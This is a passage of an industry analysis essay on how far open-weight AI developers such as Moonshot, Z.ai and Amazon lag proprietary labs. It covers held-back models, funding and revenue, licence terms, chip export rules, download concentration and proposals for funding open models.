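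*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

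### Models that proprietary labs hold back

All of these lags are measured against proprietary models that the evaluator could test, usually ones the public could use. Labs also have stronger unreleased models. If a lab holds a model back for W days, an open developer that is L days behind the public version is L + W days behind the lab.

When Amazon released Ergo, it was 175 days behind Fable 5. Anthropic's staff had been using the comparable Mythos Preview for 105 days before Fable 5 came out, so Ergo was about 280 days, or nine months, behind what Anthropic had inside the company.

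Proprietary labs had more reasons to delay releases in 2026. scaling01 thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models that summer because of legal uncertainty about models with dangerous cyber and biological abilities. The US government also introduced a voluntary cyber-risk review of certain proprietary models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the review apparently didn't cover open models. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* adds that only a few hundred approved organisations could use the American models most capable in cybersecurity. Restrictions like these delay or limit American proprietary releases but not Chinese ones, so they shorten the measured lag without making any open developer faster.

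As with training towards tests, the delay matters for speed only if it has changed. The open group's lag fell by 66 days between R1 and K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 back for over 66 days longer than OpenAI had held back the preview of o1, the open group lost ground to the labs' private models over that period. Outsiders don't know either delay. SemiAnalysis's estimates for GPT-4 and Fable suggest that labs now wait less time than they did in 2023, which would mean the open group gained more than the public lags show. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the restrictions of 2026 probably lengthened the delays.

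### Amazon Ergo as a check

Amazon is a good test of whether published reports contain most of what a developer needs, because it has plenty of money and export controls don't hold it back. Its model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 64 for K3.1 Pro. If the reports did contain most of what a developer needs, a rich newcomer that read them all should be able to come close to the best open model.

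Part of the explanation is that Amazon's team was new. Amazon had assembled it only 11 months earlier, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). The team had to settle on a design and train the model in that time, so it could make little use of anything Moonshot or Z.ai published in the autumn. Moonshot could draw on years of work on its Kimi models, much of it unpublished.

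Ergo's position also depends on which tests are used. K3.1 Pro leads Ergo by 14 points on the Progress Index, which Raschka translates into about three months. Ergo leads on both of Amazon's private task sets in the table above. Amazon considers these its most objective tests because it kept their data out of training. But the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and a model built for such work may do well on them without being better in general. Moonshot may also have put more effort into public tests, in which case the real difference between the two models is less than three months.

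Ergo is evidence against the idea that money and published reports are enough to catch up with the frontier within a year. It is weaker evidence about speed, because a single release shows a lag but not a trend. Getting within six months of the frontier in 11 months is a good result for a new team, and other developers' published methods may have helped. Amazon's next model will provide a second measurement. If it comes out a year after Ergo and is three months behind the frontier, Amazon will have covered 15 months of frontier progress in 12.

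## Whether the money, chips and openness will last

The argument for open developers depends on several of them staying well funded and continuing to publish. In late 2026 they had little trouble attracting investors. But some had begun to restrict who could sell their models, and a new American rule threatened the Chinese developers' supply of rented chips.

### Funding and revenue

Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion in July 2026, after it launched Kimi K3, according to LatePost's Chinese news article *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. By October it was about $50 billion (Kitson, 2026, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*). Moonshot plans to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early 2027 and hopes to raise $3 billion (China Money Network, 2026, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*). Z.ai and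 MiniMax are already listed, and LatePost says many people expect DeepSeek to follow in the first half of 2027.

The valuations in this table come from Kitson and China Money Network, and the revenue figures from LatePost. The dollar figures for Z.ai and DeepSeek use an exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Developer | Valuation | Revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
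| Moonshot | about $50 billion | no figure | over $300 million (June) |
| Z.ai | $66 billion | about $142 million (first half) | $1.6 billion (August) |
| MiniMax | no figure | $117 million (first half) | over $800 million (August) |
| DeepSeek | about $74 billion | about $71 million (seven months) | no figure |

The figures in the last column need caution because companies use "ARR" to mean either subscription income that recurs every year or recent sales scaled up to a full year. According to LatePost, Z.ai and MiniMax haven't clearly explained which they mean. If Z.ai means recent sales, it earned about $133 million in a single month, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. That is possible, since it released two strong models that summer, but the audited accounts will be better evidence.

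Even on the generous reading, investors are paying for most of this research. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than sixty times that of Z.ai and MiniMax combined. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) describes Moonshot closing one funding round and lining up another while open-weight AI was still losing money. LatePost explains that growth doesn't end the need for new money because an AI company has to buy or rent more chips to serve more customers, whereas an ordinary software company can add them almost for free.

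Investors can also change their minds quickly. Z.ai's shares fell by almost 30 percent the day after Moonshot launched K3, Fortune (2026) reported. Z.ai kept the cash it had, but a company with a lower share price raises less when it next sells shares. One open developer's success can therefore make it harder for another to pay for research, even as it gives the other useful methods.

In mid-2026 Lambert predicted in Interconnects that Chinese open-weight labs would be the first to run short of funding, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. Moonshot's October valuation is evidence against this so far, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because the listing hasn't happened yet and training costs are still rising.

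Alibaba's other businesses can pay for Qwen, so the company doesn't depend on the next funding round. But it has to keep deciding that publishing Qwen is good for those businesses.

### Earning money from a model that others can run

Moonshot sells subscriptions and charges software developers $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Once the weights were public, other companies could sell the same model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering K3 through one marketplace, most at Moonshot's price.

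Some companies that sell access to a model only pass requests on to its developer, which runs the model. A host runs a copy of the weights on its own chips and pays for the computing itself. Many of K3's sellers are hosts, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. Tencent is one of Moonshot's investors.

Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from hosting K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. The talks were at an early stage in August, but Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies.

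If a host sells $100 million of K3 in a year and pays Moonshot the full 30 percent, Moonshot gets $30 million without using any of its own chips. If Moonshot served those customers itself and the chips cost $60 million, it would make $40 million. For a company short of chips, the royalty may still be the better deal.

Moonshot is short of chips. TechNode (2026) reported that the company paused new subscriptions after K3's launch, when 48 hours of requests had pushed its computing cluster close to its limit. The pause is good evidence of demand at the prices Moonshot was charging, but not of profit.

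Royalties could also weaken one argument for proprietary labs, which is that competition among hosts pushes the price of an open model down to the cost of running it and leaves nothing for research. 腾讯科技 notes that K3's hosts charge almost the same price despite having different costs, which is unusual for an open model, but it found no evidence that Moonshot sets the price. Still, a host that owes Moonshot a third of its revenue can't cut prices very far. According to Outlook Business, analysts think the cost of hardware will deter most customers from avoiding the hosts by running the model themselves.

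Moonshot and the large cloud companies also had to agree on what data Moonshot would receive about how people use K3. If that data shows where the model fails, Moonshot will get some of the feedback that proprietary labs get from their own customers.

### Stricter licences

Moonshot can ask for royalties because it changed its licence. It published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a slightly altered version of the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people do almost anything with software. A year later it wrote its own licence for K3. Other Chinese developers have made similar changes:

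| Model | Main condition on commercial use |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 | The same display rule; companies that sell access to models need an agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million in a year |
| GLM-5.2 | None beyond the MIT licence |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell access to models must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds $10 billion in a year |
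| GLM-5.3-Flash | None beyond the MIT licence |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Any commercial use needs written permission |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies above a revenue threshold need an agreement; some uses are forbidden |
| Qwen3.8-Max | A $50 million revenue limit for businesses that sell model access or coding assistants |

ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026) gives the terms for MiniMax M2.7, and Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026) gives those for M3. M3's terms are looser for small companies, which no longer need permission.

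Z.ai's condition on GLM-5.3 seems to be more about safety than money. It applies only to very large companies such as Microsoft and Google, and requires a review rather than a payment. Brand and Lambert object that the licence counts the revenue of a company's "affiliates" without defining the word, so some businesses can't tell whether the rule covers them. Moonshot's threshold is far lower, and Interconnected calls it "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that sells models already exceeds it.

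These licences control the use of a model, but a rival can still read the technical report and copy its methods. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have mostly borrowed from each other in this way, so the new terms should do little to stop them. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 exempts internal use, so Z.ai can presumably run the model to study it. But the exemption ends once a company makes the model's outputs or "underlying capabilities" available to outsiders. A rival that fine-tuned K3 and sold the result would probably need Moonshot's agreement, which could slow the kind of refinement that would otherwise spread fastest.

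Another drawback for American companies is that signing a contract with Moonshot and paying it royalties gives the US government more ways to intervene, as Kevin Xu and Graham Webster argue in a post quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#23)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). An American host that only downloads a file from the internet has no dealings with its Chinese developer. The royalty clause may therefore make Moonshot's income from abroad easier to cut off.

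It is hard to tell whether restrictive terms have reduced use. Forkast compares 4.65 million downloads of DeepSeek V4-Flash, which has an MIT licence, with 2.78 million for K3, and attributes the difference to K3's licence. But GLM-5.3-Flash also has an MIT licence and had only 441,000 downloads. V4-Flash is older than both and much easier to run than K3, and these differences probably matter more than the licence.

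Some developers have loosened their terms. Tencent replaced a restrictive licence with the permissive Apache 2.0 for its Hy3 model, and Google and Meta have adopted Apache 2.0 too. The tightest terms are on some of the most capable Chinese models, which cost the most to make and would earn the most if their developers could charge for them.

### How Alibaba, Meta and Baidu changed course

Alibaba counts as an open developer because of its many downloadable Qwen models, but for about a year it kept the best ones closed. AI Central dates the change to September 2025, when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max only through its paid interface. Later flagships were also closed, including the one described in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable versions for paying customers.

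In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* calls this a change of business strategy. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) interprets the release as a way to draw customers to Alibaba's platform while the licence keeps competitors from selling the model. Within days, according to eWeek (2026), Alibaba also released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under Apache 2.0. Brand and Lambert found Qwen3.8-Max weaker than other models of its size, so Alibaba may have given up little by releasing it.

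Meta has also gone back and forth on openness. Its Llama models, released from 2023, did much to popularise open weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said open models would come later (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Four months later Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Zuckerberg gave a national reason, writing that the goal should be for American open models to be the best in the world and that restricting foreign ones wouldn't achieve this (Fortune, 2026).

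Baidu reversed its position on open models earlier. Its founder, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better. After DeepSeek released R1, Li told investors that opening the best models could greatly help adoption, and Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

All three companies opened models when somebody else was ahead, which meant they had less to protect and more to gain from attention. An open developer that took the lead would have a stronger reason to close its models, much as the American cotton and steel firms became more secretive once their new technology was established. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the open group to overtake the proprietary labs and stay ahead. Moonshot provides some evidence that a leader might stay open, since it published K3.1 Pro while it led the open group, but it was still behind the frontier.

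Chinese developers also have political encouragement to stay open. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", Krywko reports. Moonshot and Alibaba still tightened their terms that summer.

### Access to chips

American export controls stop Chinese companies from importing the most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent these chips in data centres abroad and train models over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The effect on Chinese developers will depend on how often the US government grants licences.

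Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. The estimate fits its record of a major release about every six months. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, with smaller updates in between.

Moonshot could release models less often and still advance as fast as the frontier. Suppose each major model is two months behind the frontier when it comes out, and no other open developer releases a better one before Moonshot's next. With six months between releases, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With a year between them, it averages eight. Moonshot keeps pace in both cases because each new model is still only two months behind at release, but yearly releases have to make larger improvements.

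Losing chips would slow Moonshot's progress if its next model also arrived further behind the frontier. If that model came out after a year and was five months behind instead of two, Moonshot would have covered nine months of frontier progress in twelve. Moonshot seems likely to fall further behind, because a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments as well as fewer large training runs. Other open developers could make up for the slowdown, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax face the same rule.

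Chinese chips are a partial solution. Z.ai ran the public preview of GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on them, according to its announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*. Running a model is easier to move to new hardware than training one, and moving this work frees a developer's American chips for research. Training on Chinese chips is rarer. Brand and Lambert describe LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the delivery company Meituan, as the first serious model from outside Huawei to be trained entirely on Chinese chips. Beyond the standard tests, they didn't find it especially capable for its size. Meituan has shown that such training is possible, but not that it is good enough to keep a developer no more than three months behind the frontier.

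Cloud companies abroad can still buy American chips and use them to run K3 for their own customers. Open release therefore does more to protect Moonshot's sales from the chip rules than to protect its research.

### How many developers win users

Developers with few users will find it hard to raise money. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). They counted at most one download per person per day. For most comparisons they excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses.

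Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, while the share of developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20 percent to more than half. Among models created in the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8. DeepSeek had 9.6 percent and Qwen 4.6. Longpre and colleagues think downloads may be starting to concentrate again around these two.

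A community that repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers ranked first, with 16.4 percent. The count for DeepSeek and Qwen therefore leaves out some people who use repackaged versions of their models.

In the February essay on perpetual catch-up, Lambert calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated", because only the most successful get any users and many companies set up one model and never replace it. This is closer to Longpre's result than it sounds, since Longpre's data include image generators, small models and thousands of adaptations, while Lambert is describing competition among large language models. Lambert expected that competition to push many small and medium-sized developers into specialised work.

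The number of developers has still grown. *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) found in June that open models were coming from a wider range of organisations than a year earlier. By August Lambert, who had predicted consolidation for years, admitted to seeing the opposite. One example was Thinking Machines, which makes hundreds of millions of dollars a year by helping customers fine-tune open models that are free to download.

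### How many developers the argument needs

The formula for effective research budgets gives a surprising answer. If N open labs share a fixed total of T units of compute equally, each has T/N, and its effective research budget is

r·(T/N)·[1 + s(N − 1)] = r·T·[s + (1 − s)/N]

The right-hand side gets smaller as N grows. If the labs have 500 units in total, spend 80 percent of them on research, and can use half of each other's results, each lab has an effective budget of 240 units when there are five labs, about 267 when there are three, and 300 when there are two. Mergers would therefore help the surviving labs, provided the chips stayed in the open group. When a lab stops releasing its models openly or goes bankrupt, its chips usually leave the group, and the others are worse off.

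So the sharing argument needs only two developers, as long as both are well funded. But five teams may try more approaches than two, and it is less likely that fewer than two will remain. If each developer has a one-in-three chance of failing or ending its open releases over some period, independently of the rest, at least two will remain open about 95 percent of the time in a group of five, but only 74 percent of the time in a group of three.

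The independence assumption is too optimistic because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax would all suffer from the same chip rule or the same fall in Hong Kong share prices. A developer less exposed to those risks, such as Amazon, Meta or Mistral, therefore adds more security than another Chinese start-up would. None of the three has yet come as close to the frontier as Moonshot. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was about six months behind at release.

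### Proposals for paying for open models

In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert predicts that fewer companies will publish their best models, though they will keep publishing small ones that complement their paid ones. Lambert argues that the cost of a near-frontier model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and that giving one away sacrifices more and more potential profit. Lambert proposes that many companies that rely on open models pay for one together. A $1 billion model would cost ten members $100 million each, or fifty members $20 million each.

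The chipmaker Nvidia is trying something similar with its Nemotron models and a coalition around them. It profits when more people run AI, whoever makes the model. Lambert doubts that one company can support open models permanently, because Nvidia might decide that Nemotron competes with its largest customers, lose the chip profits that fund the work, or keep its best models for itself.

A consortium has a free-rider problem, since companies that don't join can download the model too. Lambert suggests offering members early access and a say in decisions such as the model's size. These benefits may not be worth $20 million to many companies. Lambert suspects the idea would fail, because training a good model requires a team with one clear aim, and a consortium has to please all its members. A consortium would also be a single developer, so it would avoid duplicated research but lose the variety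 that is the best reason for having several developers.

Governments could pay instead. Nathan Lambert argued in a July 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), that the United States could support a fully open set of models for a fraction of what the leading labs spend. That is plausible for a developer the size Z.ai was in the year to June 2025, when it spent about $216 million on research and development compute. Matching Moonshot in 2026 would cost more. *If open source is to win, it must go public*, by Tan, Vincent and colleagues, also argues for public institutions and computing infrastructure, though mainly so that people can use AI models on fair terms. A programme with that aim might reasonably spend its money on running models for the public instead of on training a model that improves faster.

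OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica, and Anthropic also supports stricter chip controls. Both measures would make it harder for Chinese open developers to keep up, but wouldn't directly stop an American company from publishing weights. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a post quoted by Krywko that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

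The safety objection applies to any open developer, including a publicly funded one. A proprietary lab can refuse a dangerous request or close an account, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai's guardrails for GLM-5.3 were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The objection gets stronger as open models become more capable, so their progress could lead to restrictions.

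Lambert expects repeated calls for bans on open models but thinks governments can't enforce them. If the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train one and publish it, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running AI for the public. This argument is convincing for models some distance behind the leaders but less so for the most capable ones, which only a few companies can afford to train and have the most reason to keep private.
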